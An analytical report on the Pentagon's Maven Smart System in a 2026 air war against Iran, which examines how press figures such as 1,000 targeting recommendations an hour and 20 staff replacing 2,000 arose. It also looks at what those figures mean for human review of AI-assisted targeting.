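# Project Maven's targeting figures in the 2026 Iran war: what "1,000 recommendations per hour" measures and what it means for human review

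## The Maven Smart System and how a target is processed

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that applies artificial intelligence to military intelligence and targeting. It began in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. Its best-known product, software called the Maven Smart System (MSS), helped US forces choose targets in the 2026 air campaign against Iran. According to press reports, the system drew on 150 data sources, produced up to 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and let 20 people do work that once took 2,000.

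It is hard to tell what these numbers count because the units differ between reports. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports over 150 kinds of sensors and up to 1,000 targets nominated for strikes per hour. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports more than 150 feeds in addition to satellite imagery, drone footage and intercepts. It also reports 1,000 "strike options" on the first day of the war and 1,000 objects sorted into friend or foe within an hour. One kind of sensor can supply dozens of feeds, and sorting an object into friend or foe is not the same as proposing to bomb it.

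The staffing figure has the same problem. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, compares 2,000 intelligence analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people in the Iran war. But *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, attributes the figure of 20 to a series of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. What such numbers imply for the people who check targets depends on how a target moves through the software and at which points someone could have counted it.

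The war began on 28 February 2026 with joint US and Israeli strikes. The Pentagon calls the American campaign Operation Epic Fury. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was still using that number in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The fighting has not ended, and Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers in late November (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

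### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

People use "Maven" for both the programme and the software, but CSIS distinguishes them. Project Maven is the programme, which covers many lines of work, including automatic target recognition, the use of computer-vision models to find objects in images and video. The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the software in which users view those models' output alongside data from many other sources, choose targets and assign weapons. Palantir, a data-integration company, builds MSS. It became the programme's main industrial partner after Google withdrew in 2018 following employee protests.

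From 2022, different offices managed the different parts. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles intelligence from imagery and maps, produced the computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the MSS licences and managed the functions that deal with text. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that all oversight of MSS move to the digital office.

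Many accounts of the war do not distinguish Project Maven from the Maven Smart System (MSS). Klare writes that Palantir's improved version of the 2017 technology is "now renamed the Maven Smart System", and *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) describes Project Maven as a targeting and battle-management system. The distinction affects how figures should be read, because a vision model can mark thousands of objects without anyone using MSS proposing to strike any of them. "Maven identifies 1,000 per hour" could refer to the models or to the targeting software, and it would be far less remarkable if it referred to the models.

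The 20 people made up one targeting cell, the staff who find, check, rank and assign targets for a headquarters. At the conference Harper covered, a Pentagon official said MSS as a whole had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September.

### From sensor data to strike

Most of what outsiders know about the steps comes from public demonstrations, Palantir's documents and officials speaking at Palantir's conference. Pigman notes that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran. It is therefore fairly well established that the software lets people carry out these steps, but much less certain how closely staff followed them in the first days of the war.

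Suppose a missile launcher is standing beside a warehouse. A satellite photographs the site, a drone films it, and a receiver picks up radio traffic nearby. Before MSS, this material would have reached analysts through separate systems with incompatible formats, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. MSS puts it all on one map. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures sound more like an impression than a measurement, but if they are close to right, eliminating the gathering would let one analyst do the analysis of about 33, even without AI assessing any targets.

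Next, a computer-vision model analyses the imagery. According to Sandboxx, convolutional neural networks, which learn to recognise visual patterns from labelled pictures, classify people, vehicles and equipment and attach a location to each. A yellow box appears around the launcher on the user's screen. The model also gives each potential detection a confidence score, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The launcher is now a detection, meaning an object that a model has marked but nobody has yet judged to be a target. The number of detections per day depends partly on the minimum score staff accept, since a lower minimum produces more detections, including more wrong ones. Three passes by the drone may also produce three detections of the same launcher, unless the software merges them.

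An analyst then looks at the box and confirms or rejects the label. CSIS calls this step "quick and straightforward" and says MSS can speed up targeting decisions with no loss of rigour or judgment, but it gives no error rates to support this. Confirming the label shows that the object is a launcher, but not whose it is, whether it works or who is in the warehouse.

The same staff or others then fix the launcher's position precisely enough for a weapon to hit it, and check that it is a lawful target and what a strike might do to civilians nearby. Someone also has to decide how much it matters compared with everything else on the map. Klare writes that commanders can use the software to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance.

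The launcher becomes a targeting recommendation, which the military also calls a nomination, when the system presents it to a person as something to strike. The public descriptions do not make clear whether this happens before or after staff have done the checks on location and law. A thousand nominations an hour would represent an enormous amount of finished human work if those checks were already done, but a large amount of work still to do if they were not.

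The software then suggests how to carry out the strike. A function called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes a suitable weapon, and in the Pentagon's demonstrations the user compares the available aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel. These suggestions are also recommendations, so a count of recommendations can exceed the number of targets. If the software offers four combinations of aircraft and bomb for the launcher, it has produced four strike options for one target. The 1,000 options NDTV reported for the first day might therefore cover considerably fewer than 1,000 targets.

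According to Vision of Humanity, an officer reviews the proposal and either authorises the strike or forwards it to someone more senior. Accepting or dismissing the candidate is a targeting decision, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. Praising MSS at Palantir's conference in March 2026, Stanley said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. The old process was surely slow, but at each handover someone presumably also had a chance to notice a mistake.

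After the strike, sensors scan the site again and damage reports come back. According to Klare, the system can process those reports and produce a new target list within minutes. If the bomb missed, the launcher may well appear on the new list, and it would then count as two recommendations.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were a late addition to this process. They let an officer question the system in ordinary English and get answers drawn from thousands of detections and reports. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA, told the journalist Katrina Manson that they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, work out courses of action and find patterns over time. Manson's book *Project Maven* is one of the main sources for CSIS. An unnamed NGA official told her that the models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from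 computer vision. Anthropic's Claude did this work when the war began, though the company and the Pentagon were already in dispute over limits on its use. By September, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, was saying that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that users had newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

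Baker (2026) complains in *Kill Chain* that the early coverage focused on Claude when the targeting ran on Maven. This separates the two too sharply, since Claude was running inside MSS, but the dates support his point on the staffing figure. The Army exercises with the 20-person cell ran in 2023 and 2024, and Palantir did not announce that it would bring Claude to classified networks until November 2024. Most of the staffing saving, and perhaps all of it, must therefore have come from other parts of the system.

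### Four stages, four totals

Someone could have counted the launcher at each of four stages: detection, recommendation, decision and strike. Each stage has its own throughput, which is the number of items that pass through it in a given time.

A hypothetical day shows how much the counts at each stage can differ. Suppose the vision models draw 40,000 boxes. Most are repeat sightings, errors, or trucks that there is no reason to strike, and the system presents 1,200 candidates to the targeting staff. By midnight the staff have accepted 450 and dismissed 450, leaving 300 for the morning. Aircraft strike 350 of the accepted targets. The other 100 have moved, are under cloud, or had no aircraft available to strike them. Only the figure of 350 is based on the actual war, as it is close to the daily average implied by the White House count.

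| Stage | What one unit is | Total for the day | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An object that a model has marked | 40,000 | 1,667 |
| Targeting recommendation | A candidate that the system puts before a person | 1,200 | 50 |
| Targeting decision | A person's choice to accept or dismiss a candidate | 900 | 38 |
| Target struck | A target that forces attacked | 350 | 15 |

A spokesman could truthfully describe this day with any of the four totals, although the largest is more than 100 times the smallest. Only detections average over 1,000 an hour, but "up to 1,000 recommendations an hour" could also be true of the same day. If a night's worth of satellite images came in at six in the morning and the system released 1,000 of its 1,200 candidates by seven, the peak rate would be 1,000 an hour, and the staff would still be working through those candidates at midnight. A peak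 rate is of little use for estimating a day's work unless one also knows how long the peak lasted.

The bottom row is also less certain than it looks. An airfield may be one target with a dozen aim points (the exact spots the weapons are meant to hit), and it may take 20 bombs. A count of bombs or aim points would therefore be much higher than a count of targets for the same day.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

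The invented day also leaves out the many targets that are already known before the morning of the strike. US military doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, for targets that planners have prepared in advance, from dynamic targeting, for targets that forces find, or that change, too late to be included in the plan. A headquarters building or a fixed air-defence site is usually a deliberate target. Analysts may have built up a file on it over months or years, and planners schedule the strike with the day's others. The launcher beside the warehouse is a typical dynamic target. It may drive off within the hour, so the staff have to answer much the same questions about it before it leaves.

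MSS serves both. Palantir's documentation, as CSIS summarises it, lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" and computer-vision detections among the software's baseline capabilities. On the opening day of a war, forces can work through a list that staff approved long before, and so strike more targets than anyone nominated or decided on that day. Dividing that day's strikes by 24 would then give the hourly rate of attack but not of review, because much of the reviewing happened earlier.

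The obvious danger in checking a dynamic target is haste. With a deliberate target, reviewers may have had plenty of time when the file was first opened, but the danger is that the building has since changed hands or purpose and nobody has checked again.

An hourly rate of recommendations matters mostly for dynamic targets, because a known headquarters doesn't need to be found quickly. The staffing comparison also concerns dynamic targets. The assessment that CSIS quotes calls the 2003 invasion's cell of more than 2,000 people the "time-critical targeting cell", meaning that it handled targets that could not wait for the next day's plan. The 20 people in the Army's exercises were therefore compared with a cell doing that kind of work, and the comparison is much weaker evidence of how many people it takes to keep thousands of prepared target files up to date.

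## Where the 1,000-per-hour and 150-source figures come from

The 1,000-per-hour figure began in 2024 as a goal for soldiers, but by 2026 press reports described it as something the software could do. Nobody appears to have published evidence that anyone reached it. The count of data sources is better supported, though the best-documented number is 179 rather than 150, and that number is for one military command in 2024.

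### The Army's goal

The 1,000-per-hour figure goes back at least to August 2024, when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). The report described how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had developed MSS in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco wrote that Army leaders hoped to use MSS to meet "a new vision" in which firing units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets".

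People make these targeting decisions, which include rejections, so one can't infer from the goal how many targets the units would strike. If they rejected nine candidates out of ten, 1,000 decisions would leave 100 targets. Probasco also didn't specify how many units would share the work, so it's unclear whether one artillery headquarters would make all 1,000 decisions an hour or ten would divide them.

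Her evidence came from interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 with members of the corps, Pentagon intelligence officials and contractors, and from watching one development exercise. She kept the interviewees anonymous and cited no source for the 1,000 figure, so it is unclear who set the goal or why they chose that number. It looks like a round number somebody picked to be ambitious. She also did not define "high-quality", which matters because a unit could easily make 1,000 decisions an hour if it didn't have to limit its errors.

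Later that month, Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quoted a slightly different line from CSET, that the "ultimate goal" was for the system and soldiers to help a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour". This was still a goal, with a person making the decisions. But the headline combined the 1,000 figure with the 20-person targeting cell, as if small teams might handle that many targets. Probasco had treated the two separately, saying that the 20 people had matched a past performance and that Army leaders next wanted 1,000 decisions an hour from firing units.

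Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, the imagery and mapping agency, cited the figure in a speech in St. Louis on 21 May 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), he said Army leaders were "trying to leverage Maven" for this purpose. He too called it a "new vision" and counted both chosen and dismissed targets among the 1,000 decisions. MeriTalk (2025) printed the same sentence.

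Whitworth's sentence is so close to Probasco's that he or his speechwriter probably took it from her report, unless both were using the same Army text, so his speech is poor corroboration. He repeated the Army's ambition without claiming that the Army had achieved it or that his own agency had measured anything. He also said "Maven" where Probasco wrote "MSS", which caused trouble later because "Maven" also covers the NGA's computer-vision models.

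Another remark in the speech suggests that the 1,000 were not detections. MeriTalk quotes Whitworth as saying that AI helped the NGA sift through "the millions of detectors [presumably detections] we get a day". Two million a day would be about 83,000 an hour. A single headquarters would see only part of that, but 1,000 an hour would still be an oddly low goal for the vision models.

### The 2026 restatements

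The wording had changed by March 2026, when *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* in Tom's Hardware reported that Maven "can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations per hour". The article attributed this to Whitworth, as NGA director, speaking at Palantir's AIPCon 9 conference that month, and cited a report of it by The Register, a technology news site.

The attribution is almost certainly wrong. Whitworth had left the NGA in November 2025, and Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, presented Maven at the conference, which Klare dates to 12 March. DVIDS, the US military's media library, lists Stanley as the speaker in *CDAO discusses capabilities and CJADC2 at AIPCon* (2026), and Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* provides a transcript of the ten-minute talk. Stanley gave no hourly rate. He said that what he had just demonstrated "literally took hours" when the work began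 and that his team had since cut the time significantly. Quartr's *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) AIPCon 9 summary* (2026), which also covers the other presentations, mentions decision cycles falling from hours to minutes but doesn't give an hourly rate or mention Whitworth.

A footnote in *Integrated AI*, a report on Palantir, gives the title of The Register's article as *Pentagon praises Palantir tech for battlefield strike speed*. The footnote also quotes Chad Wahlquist, a Palantir architect, on the fall from 2,000 intelligence officers to 20, and Sandboxx credits The Register for the same interview. *Pentagon AI Speeds Warfare in Iran Strikes, Raising Questions of Accountability* (2026), a Daily Perspective piece that drew on The Register's coverage, includes Wahlquist's comparison and Stanley's remarks but doesn't mention Whitworth or the hourly rate. An AI system wrote that piece, so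 its omissions are weak evidence of what The Register's coverage left out.

The claim much more likely came from Whitworth's May 2025 speech in St. Louis. In the same paragraph as the claim, Tom's Hardware reports that the 18th Airborne Corps matched the 2003 targeting cell with about 20 people, and that Maven "now" has more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024. Whitworth gave both facts in that speech, alongside the figure of 1,000 decisions. The user count was ten months old by March 2026, and by May 2026 MSS had over 50,000 users, according to Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to a House subcommittee. Perhaps The Register mentioned the old speech as background and Tom's Hardware mistakenly placed it at the conference. In any case, the only statement by Whitworth that fits the claim was about a goal.

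Sandboxx wrote during the war that MSS can "nominate up to 1,000 targets for strikes per hour". It gave no source for this figure, though it did for Wahlquist's staffing figure. The added "up to" makes the number sound like the top of a measured range.

| Date | Source | Who or what produces the 1,000 | What they produce | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Probasco | Firing units | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | A hope |
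| August 2024 | Army Times | A commander, with help from soldiers and the system | Tactical decisions | The ultimate goal |
| May 2025 | Whitworth, in Breaking Defense | Units | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | A vision that Army leaders are trying to meet |
| March 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Maven | Targeting recommendations | A present capability |
| 2026 | Sandboxx | MSS | Targets nominated for strikes | A present capability, "up to" 1,000 |

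Some writers kept closer to the original. Vision of Humanity, writing about the same war, treated 1,000 tactical decisions an hour as an objective. In March 2026, Manson, the journalist who wrote *Project Maven*, described strikes on more than 1,000 targets an hour as a potential future capability.

The switch from people to software matters most for human review. In Probasco's version, the goal is for people to get through 1,000 candidates an hour. If a unit had met that goal, it would have considered all 1,000, which would be evidence that review can keep up with the software. In the Tom's Hardware version, the software produces 1,000 candidates an hour, and how many a person considers is unknown. If true, that would be a reason to worry that review can't keep up.

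The writers may have thought they were only paraphrasing. If units made 1,000 decisions an hour, the system would have to present at least 1,000 candidates an hour, and "Maven can generate 1,000 recommendations" would follow. But nobody had reported that units were deciding at that rate, and the system's ability to generate 1,000 recommendations would not show that they were, since software can present candidates that no one has time to judge.

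Leaving out the dismissals also makes the number sound more lethal than it was. A thousand decisions might lead to 100 strikes or fewer, while 1,000 targets "nominated for strikes" sounds like 1,000 things worth bombing. NDTV's version, with 1,000 objects sorted into friend or foe within an hour, at least implies that the process rejects some of them. US forces also struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which added to the confusion.

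### The lack of a measured rate

Nobody appears to have published a measured rate of 1,000 an hour, for either recommendations or decisions, from either an exercise or the war.

The closest evidence is an estimate from a senior targeting officer, who told Manson in 2024 that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it. Thirteen officers each working at 80 an hour would pass 1,000, so the Army's goal is not absurd on its face. But the officer was estimating only his own speed, not how many of his decisions were right.

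Army officers have published timings for single targets, which are easy to mistake for hourly rates. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, said in August 2024 that passing one target digitally to the weapon that would strike it took 743 minutes in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise and now took less than one, Army Times reported. If each pass takes a minute, staff can pass 60 targets an hour one at a time, or about 1,000 if they handle 17 at once. Cogbill's figure doesn't indicate how many they can handle at once.

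The figures in official accounts of the war can't be converted into recommendations or decisions per hour either, though they show heavy use of the software. Stanley told the House subcommittee that MSS and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A page later, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting across the Middle East had fallen "from weeks to hours". These presumably describe different stages of the process, but he did not say which. He also reported a fourfold increase in users and an eightfold increase in the amount of data the AI processed each day. Breaking Defense reported that officials at another conference put the Pentagon's usage at 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) a day.

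The Pentagon may have measured an hourly rate and classified it. But Stanley was presenting the programme to Congress as a success, and a confirmed 1,000 an hour would have been an obvious figure to cite if he had one he could make public.

The only capacity figures in circulation are daily, and they are too low for a sustained rate of 1,000 an hour. In an interview summarised by GZERO Media (2026), Manson put the system's capacity at 5,000 targets a day with large language models, which averages about 208 an hour.

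Even so, the software very likely could produce 1,000 recommendations in an hour. Staff could get 1,000 candidates just by accepting lower confidence scores, and the figure would then mostly reflect how they had set the software. A useful measurement would cover how many people worked, for how long, how many candidates they dismissed, and how many of their decisions later proved wrong.

### 150 and 179 data sources

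Tom's Hardware attributes its figure of more than 150 sources to Palantir's public demonstrations but does not say which one. The source types it lists are satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, signals intelligence (mostly intercepted communications) and geolocation data. The figure cannot have come from Stanley's talk at AIPCon, because the Flecto transcript has him saying only that "it's not just one data feed, it's multiple". The figure therefore rests on Palantir's presentation of its own product, with no date and no list of the sources to check.

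The figure of 179 is better sourced. CSIS takes it from Manson, who reported that US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in its version of MSS in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number had grown significantly since. In May 2026, GZERO Media cited Manson for "more than 179" feeds, which looks like the 2024 count used as a minimum rather than a new count.

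The two numbers are compatible, since 179 is more than 150 and different commands can connect different data, but neither is a count for the Iran war. Stanley told Congress that his teams had added new signals intelligence sources during the campaign and had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. The number in March 2026 was probably above 179 and may have changed from week to week.

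It is harder to decide what counts as one source. Sandboxx describes the sources as 150 "different kinds of sensors" but includes social media posts, which do not come from sensors in the ordinary sense. Breaking Defense mentions readiness reports from friendly units. In December 2025, according to Sandboxx, a US Army headquarters for southern Europe and Africa connected Maven to Dataminr First Alert, a service that supplies real-time news alerts. That is one connection, but its alerts may draw on many original reports. Ten drones over the same city could count as ten feeds or as one kind of sensor. Without a published counting rule, a rise from 150 to 179 could mean 29 new types of intelligence or 29 more cameras of a type the system already had.

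Many of the sources will also be irrelevant to a given target. A report on how many American trucks are fit to drive may help a planner, but it won't show who is in the warehouse beside the missile launcher. Users choose which datasets to see, and Probasco explains that the software can restrict access by role and security clearance. The analyst checking the launcher might have four or five relevant sources, and there may be others she isn't allowed to open.

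A count of sources also doesn't measure how old the data are. Live drone video and a register of buildings last revised five years ago each count as one source. The software may fetch the register every minute and show the time of the latest fetch, which makes an old entry look recent. A reviewer needs to know when somebody last observed the building, which may be long before the record reached the screen.

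How much a reviewer can rely on agreement between sources also depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose three sources each have a one-in-five chance of wrongly labelling the warehouse as a weapons store. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1 in 125. But if an analyst labelled the warehouse from a satellite photograph, a database copied the label, and an intelligence report quoted the database, the chance is one in five, because there was only one observation. The screen shows three sources in agreement either way, so the reviewer has to trace each record back to the original observation to tell the two cases apart.

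## What the Army exercises showed: 20 people and 2,000

The claim that 20 people can do the work of 2,000 comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps has run since 2020. MSS probably did save the corps a lot of staff time, but a 99 percent saving is doubtful. An Air Force article from the 2003 war reports that the Iraq targeting cell had 25 people, so the 2,000 were most likely the staff of the whole headquarters around it.

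### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

Scarlet Dragon started as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters in North Carolina, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. Live-fire testing began the same year. In a test in the summer of 2020, described by Bloomberg and quoted by the security news site OODA Loop, an AI program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a firing instruction to a rocket launcher, whose rocket destroyed the tank. This was presumably the corps's first experiment with MSS, which *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates to August 2020. The paper adds that the experiment "did not go especially well", so it must have involved more than hitting the tank.

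Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, counted a December 2020 exercise as the first Scarlet Dragon, MeriTalk (2024) reported. In that exercise, an algorithm identified an inflatable tank in the open from commercial satellite images, and a Marine missile system hit it, according to Army Times. Cogbill called the early rounds "a pickup game" because the corps relied on whichever units wanted to come. Other services and regional commands connected their own software and equipment in October 2021, the Space Force joined in February 2023, and NATO members took part that year.

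In each exercise, staff practise the whole process. As Probasco describes it, they find possible targets, identify and locate them, narrow them down to the lawful ones, rank them, assign them to firing units and fire. They start with simple simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets.

The corps held an exercise about every three months because the developers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing, collecting feedback and releasing. At least 21 companies took part, and some sent engineers to sit beside the soldiers. Soldiers and developers could therefore fix problems quickly. When soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with its developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

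This is a sensible way to develop software but a poor way to measure how many people it replaces, because the software, the procedures and the participants all changed between exercises. Nobody appears to have published a comparison with a second team working through the same targets without MSS. Sean Benson, a chief warrant officer in the corps, said in December 2025 that Scarlet Dragon was "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables".

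### What "match" measured

Probasco makes the staffing comparison in two sentences of her 2024 report for CSET. She wrote that the corps, with roughly 20 people, had "demonstrated an ability to match the performance" of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". She gave no source for either headcount and did not define "performance".

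Probasco's team held interviews, watched one exercise and received data from MSS itself, so her research was more substantial than those two sentences suggest. But she was studying how the military got the software built, and she left out details of how it performed because US forces were using it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco later wrote that CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had analysed MSS together, so the comparison may be based on an unpublished calculation. They date the 20-person result to 2022. CSIS dates it to 2023 and 2024, but CSIS was quoting Probasco, so her own date is probably more reliable.

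Matching the 2003 cell could be easy or hard, depending on what the researchers measured. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the air war, lists 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, which the military defined as leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and another 686 against other dynamic targets. The summary covers 720 hours, so that is about 1.2 missions an hour, or 28 a day. Twenty people with good software could plausibly keep up with that rate. But the cell must have considered more candidates than it struck, so the mission count understates its work.

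It would be harder for software to improve much on the cell's speed. In Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article from the war, the officer directing the cell's command and control described getting support to special forces within two to three minutes.

Efficiency also doesn't measure whether the targets were the right ones. Of the 156 time-sensitive missions, 102 were against weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors later found no stockpiles of them in Iraq. Some of those missions may have hit real missiles or launchers. Still, the cell, which Probasco describes as widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history, spent much of its effort on a category of target that intelligence had badly wrong. An exercise team could match its efficiency without being any better at avoiding such mistakes.

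### Who the 2,000 were

Orban describes the cell as a "25-person team" of soldiers, sailors, airmen, Marines and allied troops inside the air operations centre, the headquarters that ran the air war from a base on the Arabian Peninsula. The Air Force summary lists 1,966 staff in the entire centre on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war.

It is an inference that these 1,966 people are Probasco's 2,000. No source states it outright, and she wrote "more than two thousand". The inference still fits well, because the numbers are close and "benefitted from" describes the people supporting a cell more naturally than the cell's own members.

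If the inference is right, the comparison is between one team and a whole headquarters. The air operations centre oversaw 41,404 sorties in those 30 days, including refuelling, transport and surveillance flights. Its staff also managed about 1,200 airspace restrictions a day, ran search and rescue, and handled 30,542 nominated aim points for the planned strikes. Only about 43 percent of the staff had received formal training for such a centre, so a smaller and better-trained staff might have done the same job even in 2003.

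The cells themselves compare as 20 people against 25. The 25 may have been a single shift, but three shifts would still total only 75. Comparing everyone who supported each cell would also be fair, but nobody has published that total for the exercises. The total would have to include the company engineers who sat with the soldiers, the people who built the vision models, and the people who operated the satellites.

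A more charitable reading is that the researchers compared the centre's total output with what MSS could handle. The 30,542 nominations average about 1,018 a day. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that MSS could handle around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models. But one target can contain many aim points, and Manson's figure is not for a cell of 20, so the two figures may be similar by coincidence.

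The type of weapon matters too. The 2003 cell mostly redirected aircraft, while the corps developed MSS mainly for artillery and missiles. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the air process "significantly more complex". Each strike needs an aircraft, a crew, suitable weapons, radio frequencies and often a tanker, and must fit into a plan with hundreds of other targets. Planning a day of strikes normally takes 72 hours. They think AI could bring a 20-for-2,000 improvement to air planning as well, but they present this as a proposal and note that the tools they have in mind do not exist.

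They published this in July 2026, after months of an air campaign against Iran. Press reports that the campaign needed a staff of 20 therefore apply a result from artillery exercises to an air war. Some of the saving should carry over, since finding and ranking targets is similar in both. But an air campaign also requires scheduling aircraft, crews and tankers, which the corps's 20 people did not have to do on that scale.

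Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the development of MSS at the corps, gave a much smaller estimate of the saving. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* reports that he described a classified study on a podcast. In that study, he said, staff using Palantir's system needed a tenth as many people to plan a campaign as large as the Iraq war. At that ratio, work that took 2,000 people would take 200. He added that the system would have improved since, and the study may have covered more kinds of work than the exercise did. But O'Callaghan had good reason to give the most impressive figure he could defend, and the figure he gave for an Iraq-scale campaign was a tenfold saving.

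### What a war adds

An inflatable tank in an open field is about the easiest kind of target. It doesn't move, nobody is jamming the sensors, and there are no families in the next building. The exercises include a step for ruling out unlawful targets, but on a military range the organisers already know which targets are lawful, and a mistake harms nobody. The Department of War describes Scarlet Dragon as a "minimum-risk environment".

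*Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes how the 2003 team did this work for real strikes. Before each strike, they estimated the likely harm to civilians and chose a weapon and method of delivery to reduce it, based on how the bomb would fragment and the direction of attack. They also checked for protected sites such as mosques and hospitals. If the expected harm was high, their report went up the chain of command, in some cases as far as the defence secretary. The article is Air Force publicity, so it doesn't establish how well the team did this work, but it shows what the staff had to spend time on.

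Software can prepare such a report faster, but it doesn't speed up the defence secretary's answer. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that policy had been the limiting factor there (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*). The four-star general in charge of Central Command had to approve every bomb. An exercise that leaves out such waits will overstate how much a smaller, faster cell can achieve.

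In an exercise, unlike in a war, the organisers know where every target is, so they can count how many the staff missed and how many times they chose the wrong thing. The corps could have published error rates alongside the headcount, which would have shown whether the 20 people were as accurate as a larger staff.

### How later accounts restated the comparison

Within weeks, coverage no longer distinguished between a cell and the people supporting it. In August 2024, Army Times reported that the 2003 cell "used more than 2,000 staffers" and that 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload". On an earnings call later that year, Palantir executives described "a 2,000-staff targeting cell", as The Stack reported in *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000*.

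By March 2026, during the war with Iran, Palantir's Chad Wahlquist was describing a fall from 2,000 intelligence officers to 20. *Integrated AI* quotes him as saying that there would "normally" be 2,000, which makes that number sound like the usual staffing for this work. But Probasco had compared a single exercise with an exceptional cell in one war.

It is also hard to find 2,000 intelligence officers in the records. The Air Force deployed 1,356 intelligence personnel of all ranks for the whole 2003 war. Other services supplied intelligence staff too, so the total across all the forces was probably above 2,000, but these people did not all work for one targeting cell.

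CSET's wording became less careful. In 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that the corps had done with a 20-person team what had "required a team of 2,000", and they used "20 do the work of 2,000" as shorthand for the improvement they hoped to see elsewhere. They cite Probasco's 2024 report, so the stronger wording doesn't rest on new published evidence. In the same paper, they list as a risk of these systems that leaders may underestimate how many people and how much time a decision needs, a mistake that a commander would make by taking the shorthand literally.

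A syndicated TokenRing article (2026) credited Scarlet Dragon 26-1, an exercise held in December 2025, with meeting the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. Its headline claimed that the exercise "achieves 1000 targets per hour". There is little reason to trust that headline. The Department of War's account of the exercise gives no hourly rate, and the article also presented the cut in handover time to under a minute as a result of the exercise, although Cogbill had announced that cut 16 months earlier.

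### Times, rates and accuracy

The best-known timing from the exercises is the handover time, which fell from 743 minutes for the inflatable tank to under one minute by August 2024. The starting time was unusually slow. The corps and the Marines were trying out a new system, and first-attempt delays probably account for many of the 743 minutes. In 2003, according to Orban, the Iraq cell was already sending aircraft to targets within minutes of identifying them. The improvement is real for the corps, which previously had no easy access to satellite data for its artillery, but the figures don't show that targeting in general became 743 times faster. The handover time also excludes any checking staff did before sending the target.

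Whitworth, then head of the NGA, gave a rougher figure for a longer part of the process. He said in May 2025 that during a recent exercise, one unit's targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. He did not name the unit or give the number of targets.

The only published comparison of one person's speed with and without the software comes from the targeting officer, who gave Manson an estimate of 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes, or about 2.7 times as fast. If all 2,000 staff worked that much faster, the same work would still take 750 people, so faster decisions alone can't explain a 99 percent saving in staff. The rest of the saving would have to come from tasks that people no longer did.

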